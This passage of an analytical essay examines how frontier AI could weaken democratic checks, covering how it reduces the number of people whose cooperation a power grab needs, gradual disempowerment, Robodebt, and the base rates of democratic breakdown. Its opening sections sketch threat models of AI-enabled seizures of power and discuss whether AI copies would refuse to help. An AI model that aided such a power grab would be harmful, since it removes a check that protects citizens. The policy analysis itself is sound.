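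These are scenarios rather than forecasts. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, and the first two also assume that governments or armies have put it into important positions. Exclusive access seems the nearest danger, because no army has replaced its soldiers with robots, while models can already find and exploit software flaws without human direction. But even an excellent political strategy needs judges, officials and soldiers to go along with it.

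### How much difference the number of people makes

A simple calculation shows why replacing people matters. Suppose a president wants to stay in office illegally and needs 50 people to cooperate. Each of them refuses with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, and a single refusal stops the plan. The chance that nobody refuses is:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08, or 8%

If AI does the work of 45 of these people, the president needs only five, and the chance becomes:

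0.95^5 ≈ 0.77, or 77%

The plan becomes about ten times as likely to succeed, even though the five remaining people are no more willing to break the law than before. The size of the effect depends on how likely each person is to refuse.

| Chance that each person refuses | Nobody refuses out of 50 | Nobody refuses out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 95% |
| 5% | 8% | 77% |
| 20% | about 0.001% | 33% |

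Real people do not decide independently. Soldiers watch what other soldiers do, and officials take advice from the same lawyers. If there were a 5% chance that everyone would refuse together and a 95% chance that nobody would, the plan would succeed 95% of the time whether it needed 50 people or five. Leaders also choose subordinates they expect to obey, so refusal is less likely than among people picked at random.

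One refusal is also rarely enough to stop a plan. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order. Public outcry over the resignations still forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office the following August. If the plan in the example could survive up to four refusals among the 50 people, its chance of success would rise from 8% to about 90%. The need for human cooperation is therefore a weaker check than the basic calculation suggests, so AI would have less of a check to remove.

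AI systems might refuse too. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, asks it to act as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed. If the AI in the example had an even chance of refusing, the five-person plan would succeed about 39% of the time instead of 77%. But copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, so a million of them may provide little more protection than one. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the constitution does not apply to the models that Anthropic supplies to the Defense Department, where a refusal could matter most.

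### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Citizens could lose influence without anyone plotting against them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. States that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens or restricting their freedoms. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws, leaving voters with little effect on what the state did.

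The closest comparison is with rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other resources. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the resource money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Scholars disagree about how much this harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over very long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norwegians still do their country's work and pay high taxes, so we can't learn from Norway what happens when a state needs neither its people's work nor their taxes.

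This dependence continues in the United States, where income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024. The treatment of retired people also gives some reason for optimism. Most of them do no paid work and many receive more from the state than they currently pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. Free elections can evidently protect people whose labour a government does not need. But elections might not stay free if a government needed almost nobody's labour, since it would then have less to lose by taking the vote away.

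Sharing the wealth from AI would not necessarily solve this. Amodei suggests a universal basic income or capital accounts for everyone if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state gains economic leverage over people who live on money it distributes. Accounts that people own would probably give the state less leverage than monthly payments, which it could stop. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI use early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would also make AI a larger source of state revenue, so citizens would need firm legal rights to the proceeds.

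### Decisions that outrun courts and legislatures

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is an early example of a government acting faster than people could challenge it. The scheme used annual tax records to estimate what welfare recipients had earned each fortnight, and demanded repayment when the figures did not match. Officials had previously followed up about 20,000 mismatches a year, but at one stage the automated scheme was sending that many letters a week. Recipients had to prove they owed nothing. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that the method was unlawful, after using it against more than 400,000 people.

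*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that Robodebt's automation insulated ministers from the harm, so the policy lasted longer than it could have under a human bureaucracy. This is plausible, because officials handling each case would have heard the complaints themselves. But human judgement failed too, since officials went ahead despite legal advice in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful. Robodebt used simple software. A government with frontier AI could make much more complicated decisions at the same speed, including some that the people affected could not check against their payslips.

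Laws could also change too quickly. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that rules that AI agents revised in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and would amount to arbitrary power. It adds that perfect enforcement could obstruct reform. The Americans who sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960 helped change the rules by breaking them, which they could not have done if a machine had kept them out. AI could also make legal decisions more consistent, which would help people whose cases now depend on which official they get. Whether it would also restrain the government depends on who controls the AI.

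### AI as an aid to oversight

AI could also help people monitor governments. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched a project whose software, Rosie, examines legislators' expense claims and publishes the suspicious ones. Page says this work would otherwise take enormous time, and he expects citizens to use AI to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with their past statements. He cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true information from false. People who used ordinary internet searches improved about as much, so the experiment suggests that AI is a useful source of information, but not that it gives citizens a new advantage.

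Legislatures might gain more from AI. Senator Jay Rockefeller could not consult his staff about the NSA's programmes, but an AI system approved for classified material could have explained them to him without revealing them to another person. The Justice Department could also use AI to review the reason for every FBI search of an American's messages, instead of reviewing only a sample of the searches.

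The reviewers would still need the records. No AI system could have audited the searches that the FBI's filtering tool left uncounted, and a government that controls the files can usually decide what auditors see. Detecting an abuse is also easier than stopping it. Rosie can identify a suspicious restaurant bill but cannot make a legislator repay the money. AI therefore helps overseers most where they already have legal access to information and the authority to act on it, and mainly helps the government where they have neither.

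Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates to represent people's interests. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. A country that limited its use of AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that did not, so some remedies would require international agreement.

### Amodei's proposals for civil liberties

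Amodei's June 2026 essay proposes several legal protections against government misuse of AI. He would close the legal gap that lets agencies buy Americans' data, make autonomous weapons subject to courts and legislation, ban their domestic use, and give people facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

He suggests that judges or a legal review panel could control an off switch for the weapons, that developers could train the systems to respond to legitimate authority, or both. The switch is safer. Forethought warns that if powerful AI deferred completely to a court, the court could seize power. Today, an army would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to govern. A court that could only switch weapons off would have much less power to abuse, though it might disable the country's defences at a bad moment. It would also have to act within minutes,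 and courts seldom act that quickly.

Congress has considered a weaker version. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they select targets. The military would oversee these controls, rather than judges. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. In late October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for robust limits in the bill.

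The domestic ban is probably the most valuable of these proposals, because it would keep human soldiers and police in the situations where refusing orders matters most. Violations would also be fairly easy to detect. Forethought tentatively suggests a similar rule, with exceptions for foreign invaders and hostile AI systems inside the country. A president might abuse these exceptions by describing protesters as foreign agents.

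A larger gap is that the ban covers only fully autonomous weapons. If one officer approved the actions of a thousand drones, a human would remain in control, but the president would need one person's cooperation instead of a thousand people's. Forethought addresses this more directly by proposing that no individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that larger decisions should require approval from more people. The protection comes from the number of people who can refuse, so a law should set a minimum for that number as well as ban full autonomy.

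Equal access to AI would have helped someone with a Robodebt notice, who could have used it to check the calculation and write an appeal. Amodei compares such access to the constitutional right to a lawyer. As with lawyers, a formal right to AI might mean little to people who could not afford to use it, and an equally capable model would not reveal evidence that the government kept secret. People would also have to know that the government was acting against them, which the targets of secret surveillance usually do not. If both sides could produce legal arguments instantly, judges would have far more to read.

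None of these three measures deals with hidden loyalties inside an AI company. For that, Amodei wants regulation and stronger internal checks on companies. One example he gives is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. All the measures would have to be in place before a leader could defeat them. Legislators have a reason to agree early, because none of them can yet be sure who will control the most powerful systems.

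### Regime type as a moving target

Frontier AI could change a government's regime type, because it may change how much the government needs other people. V-Dem's ratings for 2025 describe countries that still depended on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A democracy could replace many of these people with AI and keep its rating for years, because its leaders might still obey the courts after gaining the means to ignore them, and the rating would fall only once they used those means.

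A democracy that turns authoritarian while holding frontier AI may also be less likely to recover than one that does so without it. AI could help an elected leader escape the checks on his power, then resist the strikes, protests and mutinies that have brought down other autocrats. No democracy has yet ended this way, and in late 2026 the American government still needs the cooperation of millions of people. Both facts support preferring a democratic holder today, but an agreement to supply chips or share weights may outlast the government that signs it, so the supplier should also consider what a later, less democratic government could do with the same systems.

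## How often do democracies stop being democracies?

A supplier of chips or model weights to a democracy needs to know how likely the country is to stay democratic while it has them. A starting estimate is the base rate, meaning how often comparable democracies have ended in the past. Estimates of this rate range from less than one in 3,000 a year to more than one in 50, mainly because they are based on different groups of countries.

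### How the scores are made

V-Dem asks experts detailed questions about each country, such as whether the legislature would investigate officials who broke the law. They answer most questions on a scale from 0 to 4. Some experts are stricter than others, so a statistical model adjusts for this. V-Dem then combines the answers into indices. Its Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) covers elections, the right to vote, free expression and free association. A separate liberal component (L) covers civil liberties and the limits that courts and the legislature place on the executive. The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) combines the EDI and L:

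LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × (EDI^1.585 × L)

The formula puts half its weight on the product of the two scores, so strong courts add little where elections are a sham. In 2025 the United States had an EDI of 0.74 and averaged about 0.76 on the three parts of the liberal component. With these values, the formula gives 0.58, close to the published LDI of 0.57.

Freedom House uses a simpler method. Its analysts discuss their proposed scores with outside advisers. They award only whole points, so a country can become somewhat less free without losing a point.

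Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in 2025. They find 44 countries, with 41% of the world's population, moving towards autocracy and 18 moving towards democracy. A country is counted among the 44 when small yearly falls in its Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) score add up to more than 0.1. Sixteen of the 44 were already autocracies when their decline began. The other 28 are cases of backsliding, which means a substantial loss of democratic quality in a democracy. Freedom House found that 54 countries lost points in 2025 and 35 gained them. It was the twentieth year in a row in which declines outnumbered improvements.

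The average level of democracy has fallen back to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population, but only to its 1995 level if they are weighted equally. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of the report's conclusions overstated. They point out that the LDI did not change by a statistically significant amount in 175 of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025.

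### Decline and breakdown

A country's democracy score can fall considerably while it remains a democracy. Greece has declined since 2019 and is no longer a liberal democracy on V-Dem's scale, but it still holds free and fair elections. Political scientists speak of a breakdown only when a country stops being a democracy altogether, which in practice means falling below a cutoff that researchers have set on a continuous scale. Mexico fell below V-Dem's cutoff in 2024, but it remains so close that it might still count as a democracy.

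Democratic decline often leads to breakdown. Of the 28 democracies on V-Dem's current list of declining countries, 15 (54%) have broken down. The true share could be higher, because eight of the remaining 13 joined the list only this year or last and may still break down. It could also be lower, because countries that recover leave the list, and those that stop declining early never join it.

An earlier study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), used the same kind of data back to 1900 and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Democracies rarely began a serious decline, but once they did, only about one in five avoided breakdown. Wealth made a decline less likely to start, but did not help a country avoid breakdown after that. Strong courts helped at both stages. The start of a decline in a rich country that holds frontier AI is therefore very bad news, because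 the country's wealth no longer protects it.

### How elected leaders remove checks

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued that open coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common since the Cold War. Leaders who want more power now tend to use what she calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on the executive one at a time, mostly through legal means such as new laws, referendums or friendly courts. Because the leader won an election and each change has some legal basis, opponents have no obvious moment to resist.

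El Salvador is a clear example. Nayib Bukele won the presidency in 2019. In his first years the Supreme Court often ruled against him, and according to Freedom House he often defied it. His party then won a large majority in the legislature, which in 2021 replaced the attorney general and every judge of the court's constitutional chamber. The new judges soon set aside a constitutional ban on re-election. Bukele ran again in 2024 and won by a landslide, helped by a very popular crackdown on gangs. In 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five years to six.

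V-Dem now classes El Salvador as an electoral autocracy. Its voters could have stopped the decline but mostly approved of it. Nord and colleagues compare the speed of the decline from 2019 to 2021 to that of a military coup, but nobody seized a television station or suspended the constitution. An AI supplier whose contract allowed it to withdraw after a coup would therefore have had no grounds to do so.

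Soldiers have overthrown governments in nine African countries since 2019, by Freedom House's count. But coups tend to happen in poor countries with weak institutions, and none of the nine is close to holding frontier AI.

### Base rates

The best-known research on which democracies survive links survival to income. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Where income per person was below $1,000 a year in 1985 prices, a democracy had about a one in eight chance of collapsing each year. No democracy collapsed where income was above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, shortly before its army took over.

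They counted 40 collapses in all. If about 40 countries were democratic in a typical year, close to V-Dem's figure of 36 for 1975, then around 2.5% of democracies collapsed each year. That is a crude average over a period when many democracies were poor and two superpowers were willing to back dictators.

Freedom House's ratings give a more recent rate. Of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free for the next 20 years, which means about 0.67% lost the rating each year. That figure is too high as a rate of breakdown, because a country that drops to Partly Free may still be a democracy. But it leaves out the weaker democracies that were rated Partly Free in 2005, and these did much worse. Over the same period, 19 countries fell from Partly Free to Not Free, while 9 rose to Free and stayed there.

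Old, rich democracies seem safer still. Good Authority published estimates of the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States, using a model based on income, economic growth, political history and the politics of neighbouring countries. The risk peaked at almost one in 25 in the nineteenth century and had fallen to less than one in 3,000 by 2016, a level at which no democracy had ever failed.

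Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy*, similarly challenged the view that democracy is in serious danger in the United States. He has also argued that the world remains nearly as democratic as it has ever been, and that almost all of the recent deterioration is what one would expect from countries that are poorer than older democracies and have newer institutions. *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, from Stanford's Europe Center, adds a qualification from his work that American democracy could well lose quality without breaking down.

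The one-in-3,000 figure deserves some suspicion. According to Good Authority, the model's risk estimate was 78 times the American figure for Weimar Germany in 1932 and 203 times for Chile in 1972. Those multiples imply a risk of at most 2.6% for Germany and 7% for Chile, yet both became dictatorships the following year. Models of this kind can distinguish rich countries from poor ones, but they don't account for who has just won an election or what that person intends to do.

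The estimate also relied on the Polity scale, and by the end of 2020 the United States had fallen just below that scale's threshold for a democracy. Few people would say that American democracy broke down that year, since the president who lost the election did leave office. Still, the same scale recorded a breakdown four years after the estimate, which casts some doubt on a risk as low as one in 3,000.

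History gives reasons for both worry and calm about whether democracies will last. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that the danger to American democracy was foreseeable from older, more historical theories, but not from many recent ones. A contribution to the debate *Why Democracies Survive* warns against generalizing from Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany, because they were terrible exceptions.

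### What a small yearly risk adds up to

An agreement on AI might need to last for decades. If the yearly risk of breakdown is h, a democracy gets through one year with probability 1 − h and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance that it breaks down at some point is therefore:

1 − (1 − h)^T

A 1% annual risk of democratic breakdown comes to about 18% over 20 years, and a 0.5% annual risk to about 10%. If five democracies hold frontier AI and each has a 1% annual risk, the chance that at least one breaks down within 20 years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

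| Yearly risk | Where the rate comes from | One holder, 20 years | At least one of five holders, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033% | Model of the United States in 2016 | 0.7% | 3% |
| 0.5% | Illustration | 10% | 39% |
| 0.67% | Loss of Free status, 2005 to 2025 | 13% | 49% |
| 1% | Illustration | 18% | 63% |
| 2.5% | Rough average for democracies, 1950 to 1990 | 40% | 92% |

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, but it probably falls as a democracy ages and jumps once a decline has begun. The choice of rate matters far more than this assumption. The problem is nearly negligible at the rate in the top row, but at 1% we should expect to deal with a former democracy that has frontier AI.

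### Why democracies fail together

The figures for five holders also rest on the assumption that countries fail independently of one another, which is certainly false. Nord and colleagues count 73 countries becoming more democratic in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed, and 50 becoming less democratic in 2021.

These waves have several causes. Countries suffer the same shocks, such as the Depression of the 1930s or the pandemic. Leaders also copy one another; Freedom House describes how Russian laws against foreign-funded groups spread to Central Asia, Africa and the Americas. Large democracies also help small ones survive. In 2025 the American government cancelled about $80.5 billion in foreign aid, some of which had paid for independent media and civil society groups, and stopped commenting on whether foreign elections were fair.

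When democracies break down in waves, the chance that at least one in a group fails is lower than if their risks were independent, but the chance that most of them fail is much higher. Suppose each of five holders has an 18% chance of breaking down within 20 years. If the risks are independent, at least one holder fails in 63% of cases, and all five fail in only about one case in 5,000. If the holders always fail together, the chance of at least one failure and the chance of five are both 18%. The true figures lie somewhere in between. A coalition of democracies would find the collapse of most of its members the hardest outcome to survive. The likely holders are closely tied to the United States, so trouble there would probably spread.

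### Countries that came back

Poland's democracy began to decline in 2015 under the Law and Justice party, which took control of much of the judiciary and the public media. A broad coalition led by Donald Tusk won the 2023 election and started to undo these changes. Brazil's decline began with the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 and sped up after Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency in 2018. He lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in 2022, and a court later convicted him of attempting a coup. Neither country stopped being a democracy on V-Dem's measure. Bolivia did, but it soon became one again.

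Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70% of the democratic declines in the current wave. This is compatible with the finding that most declining democracies break down, because a reversal can come after a breakdown. Elections were often the turning point, usually around the end of a leader's first term.

Recovery can be partial or temporary. At the end of 2025, Poland's score was still below its 2015 level, and Zambia, which had restored democracy by 2022, had fallen back below the threshold for a democracy. Recovery is also slow. Poland waited eight years for a change of government and Brazil about six. An AI lead lasts for months, so a government could do lasting damage with frontier AI long before voters could remove it from office.

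### The United States

For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year fall in US data going back to 1789. Its world rank fell from 20th to 51st. Nord and colleagues calculate that a decline of this size took about four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán, eight in Serbia, and around a decade in India and Turkey.

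| Component | Earlier score | Score for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set by the legislature | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Limits set by the courts | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |
| Clean elections, right to vote, elected officials | Same as 2025 | No change since 2024 |

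Congress accounts for the steepest fall. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. His administration repeatedly cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and he dismissed independent inspectors general in at least 17 agencies. The experts concluded that Congress had become unlikely to investigate even illegal acts by the executive. Trump's supporters see much of this as an elected president properly taking charge of his own branch. The Supreme Court has ruled for him in some cases and against him in others, including the case over his tariffs.

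The steady score for elections is less reassuring than it looks because V-Dem's experts reassess most questions about elections only in years when a country holds one. The 2025 score describes the November 2024 election, which was free and fair, so the score could not have fallen whatever happened in 2025. That year Trump ordered changes to voter registration and postal voting without Congress, and courts blocked many of them.

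Freedom House judged the decline less severe. It lowered the United States from 84 points to 81, with 32 out of 40 for political rights and 49 out of 60 for civil liberties, and still rates the country Free. The score is the country's lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002, and it follows a 12-point decline over two decades under presidents of both parties. Freedom House and V-Dem disagree more about the size of the decline than its direction. The United States fell most on restraints on the executive, which V-Dem weights more heavily, while most Americans' daily freedoms changed far less.

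Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (March 2026) predicted that the midterms would test what remained of American electoral democracy. It warned that a bill requiring proof of citizenship to register could keep millions from voting, since about half of registered voters had no valid passport in their current name. In November, the governing party lost both houses of Congress. A government that had captured the electoral system would hardly have allowed that, so the result is good evidence that voters can still act as a check. Hearings by the new majority would also begin to repair the component that fell furthest.

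The midterms did not change the executive, however. Poland and Brazil reversed their democratic decline when voters replaced the head of government, but Trump's term runs until January 2029. V-Dem will not publish its scores for 2026, including new ones for elections, until next year.

The United States is one of the oldest and richest democracies, so its risk of breakdown should be tiny. But it is also a democracy in steep decline, and about half of such democracies have broken down. The first estimate now looks far too low because it leaves out everything that has happened since 2016. The second is probably too high for a country where the ruling party has just lost an election and accepted fairly ordinary limits on its power to change the rules. Nobody has the data to settle the question, but a risk of a few per cent over the next several years seems easier to defend than either extreme.

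### Are the experts too gloomy?

All of V-Dem's findings depend on expert judgement, which alarming news may influence. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng instead used measures that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They found little evidence that the world had become less democratic over the past decade. Experts may have become harsher, giving the same conduct a lower score than before. Or leaders may now undermine democracy in subtler ways that simple counts miss. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation, but they thought the existing evidence did not justify claiming it.

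Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, replied in defense of V-Dem's approach. They argued that any measure has to balance the risk of bias against that of leaving out much of what democracy is. Election results are easy to count, but they are weak evidence of whether judges are independent or editors are afraid. The V-Dem scholars also checked whether their experts had become harsher over time and found little evidence of this.

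El Salvador suggests how a simple count of election results can mislead. Bukele's landslide counts as one more incumbent win, and the count treats popular leaders the same as those who have removed the judges in their way. Expert ratings have a different problem. If experts everywhere had become slightly more pessimistic, their ratings would fall much as they would in a slow worldwide decline in democracy.

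*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) took a middle position. It used observable facts to predict what the expert scores should be, and found a real decline that began later and was milder than some of the indices show. Freedom House's scores matched the observable facts particularly badly. In a rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng noted that everyone in the debate accepts that some countries are backsliding or breaking down.

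That last point limits how much the dispute matters for AI. The dispute is mostly about the world average, and very few countries are likely to hold frontier AI. In the American case, anyone can count the executive orders and the dismissed inspectors, but experts have to judge how many points to deduct for them. The direction of the American score is therefore much more certain than its exact level.

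### Autocracies change too

Authoritarian governments are no more permanent than democratic ones. Of the countries that Freedom House rated Not Free in 2005, 71% have stayed that way, compared with more than 85% of those it rated Free. Some of the others opened up, and a few became democracies. Many autocracies have become more repressive, though not always with a change of label. The number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025, and Azerbaijan's score fell from 33 to 6 over two decades in which it was always rated Not Free.

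China is a closed autocracy in every year of V-Dem's 50-year table, but the kind of autocracy has changed. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, the party's leaders tried to prevent another one-man dictatorship. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to two terms, and both Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao eventually handed power to a successor. Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, had the limit removed in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022. According to Freedom House, he has concentrated authority to an unprecedented degree, and China's score for media freedom reached zero in 2018.

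None of this moved China into a different regime type, but it may have made China considerably more dangerous to its neighbours, if Jessica Weeks is right that personalist rulers start more conflicts than leaders who answer to a civilian elite. A later leader could reverse the change just as quietly. Xi turned 73 in June 2026, so a 20-year agreement on AI would very probably have to work with at least one Chinese leader whom nobody can yet name.

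## How should partners that are neither clearly democratic nor clearly authoritarian be judged?

An AI supplier can learn much more from the regime type of Sweden or North Korea than from that of India, Turkey, Hungary or Singapore. These last four are hybrid regimes, which mix democratic institutions with authoritarian practice, so regime classifications differ on them or place them near the border between categories. The Gulf monarchies that now buy large numbers of American chips pose a different problem, because they are plainly authoritarian but democracies have chosen them as AI partners.

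### Real elections on a tilted field

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced the term "competitive authoritarianism" in 2002 and developed it in a book in 2010. In such a regime, elections are the main route to power and the opposition can win them, but the government abuses the state to give itself a large and unfair advantage. It may spend public money on its campaign, arrange for friendly businessmen to buy the newspapers, or send tax inspectors to the opposition's donors. In a full autocracy, the rulers have no real reason to fear an election.

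Turkey is a good example of a country that is neither clearly democratic nor clearly authoritarian. The opposition won the mayoralty of Istanbul in 2019 and again in 2024, but in March 2025 the authorities arrested the mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, days before his party chose him as its presidential candidate. Singapore fits this description less well. Opposition parties compete there legally, but the People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and won 87 of 97 elected seats in 2025.

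Hybrid regimes often change. Of the 35 competitive authoritarian regimes that Levitsky and Way identified in the early 1990s, 15 had become democracies by 2008. But according to Freedom House, fewer than half of the countries it rated Partly Free in 2005 still have that rating, and most of the rest are now Not Free. A supplier should therefore expect a hybrid partner to change during a long agreement, probably by becoming more authoritarian.

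### Where the ratings disagree

The table combines the 2025 scores from Nord and colleagues with those in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. The electoral and liberal scores are the two components of V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI).

| Country | V-Dem class | Electoral score | Liberal score | Overall LDI | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.36 | Partly Free, 48 |
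| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Partly Free, 65 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.26 | Partly Free, 62 |
| Turkey | Electoral autocracy | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 | Not Free, 32 |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.08 | Not Free, 18 |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.05 | Not Free, 9 |

V-Dem ranks Singapore first among the four hybrids, while Freedom House ranks it third, 17 points behind Hungary. Singapore's liberal score is about the same as the United States' 0.75. Singapore's government seems fairly well restrained by law but very hard to vote out.

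The disagreement about India is almost the reverse. Freedom House gives India 31 of 40 points for political rights, only one fewer than the United States. V-Dem gives it an electoral score of 0.38, about half the American one. Part of the gap is probably because V-Dem counts free expression as part of electoral democracy, while Freedom House counts it as a civil liberty, a category in which India gets only 31 of 60 points. Indian elections can hurt the government. In 2024 Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party lost its majority and had to govern in coalition.

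V-Dem also puts Singapore and Turkey in the same class, although Singapore's overall score is three times as high. Four of V-Dem's principal investigators, in their commentary on the 2026 report, call the class boundaries arbitrary and warn that countries in the same class may be quite dissimilar. For a borderline country, a supplier would do better to look at the component that matters for the decision. For example, Singapore looks much safer than Turkey if the worry is a government that ignores its judges.

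Davenport and Armstrong found that repression starts to fall only near the top of the democracy scale, so a government with a middling score may repress about as much as an autocratic one.

### Hungary after Orbán

On 12 April 2026 Hungarian voters ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power. *Elections in Hungary* (Gizińska, 2026) reports that with almost all votes counted, Péter Magyar's Tisza party had 53% of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats, because the electoral system favours the winner. Four years earlier Orbán's party, Fidesz, had won 135 seats with 54% of the vote under the same system. Orbán conceded that night, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*. Under competitive authoritarianism, as in Hungary, a government can tilt elections in its own favour and still lose them.

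Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, judges the government's first four months to be good overall, despite some stumbles. It closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had used to intimidate civil society groups, and set up an agency to recover stolen public assets. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) attributes the speed of these changes to high public trust and a majority large enough to amend the constitution. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, thinks undoing the damage will be harder than winning the election was, partly because of traps Orbán left behind.

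Magyar's majority lets him dismantle Orbán's system, but it also means that parliament can do little to restrain him. As Carothers points out, Tisza governs without coalition partners. Hungary may therefore have a government with democratic intentions before it has strong checks on that government's power.

V-Dem's current label for Hungary still describes 2025, when Orbán was in office. A supplier that followed the label strictly would refuse Magyar's government because of what Orbán did. The same delay would lead it to keep supplying a democracy for months after the country turned authoritarian.

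### What the Gulf states and India receive

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are autocracies, not hybrids. Saudi Arabia holds no national elections. In the UAE, voters selected by the rulers choose half the members of an advisory council, which cannot remove the government. V-Dem classes both countries as closed autocracies, along with Qatar.

On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department let the UAE government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42 (Abu Dhabi's leading AI company), its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

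| Partner | What it receives | Who operates it | Main known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Advanced chips and servers; American AI services | G42 and American companies | Only the government and approved companies can buy without a licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, under a November 2025 authorisation | Humain, a state-owned company | Security and reporting requirements |
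| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Qai, a state-backed company, for 100,000; American companies for 200,000 | Washington has not published all the details |
| India | Chips, hosted models and data centres | Mostly American companies with Indian partners | Ordinary contracts and Indian law |

The Qatari figures come from iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a technology company's blog post, so they are less certain than the rest. The largest projects in India are commercial. Google, for example, announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam. The Biden administration had planned to cap India's chip imports, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025.

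These deals cover chips and services, not the weights of closed American models. But a company that serves its model from a Gulf data centre has to keep a working copy of the weights there, and a government with its own chips can run models with published weights without anyone's permission.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI and to reduce dependence on China. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* dates the group's founding declaration to 11 December 2025 and says nine countries form it. By V-Dem's classification, four are liberal democracies (Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Australia) and three are electoral democracies (the United States, Britain and Israel). The other two are Singapore and the UAE. Taiwan, a liberal democracy that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, had only guest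 status.

India joined the group in February 2026. Indian commentators first thought it was about semiconductors, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the State Department had always presented it as more about AI. Some observers called it a club whose members could control chokepoints in the supply chain.

The group of Pax Silica signatories grew at a summit in June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten new countries. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the Commission had signed for the whole EU, which includes Hungary.

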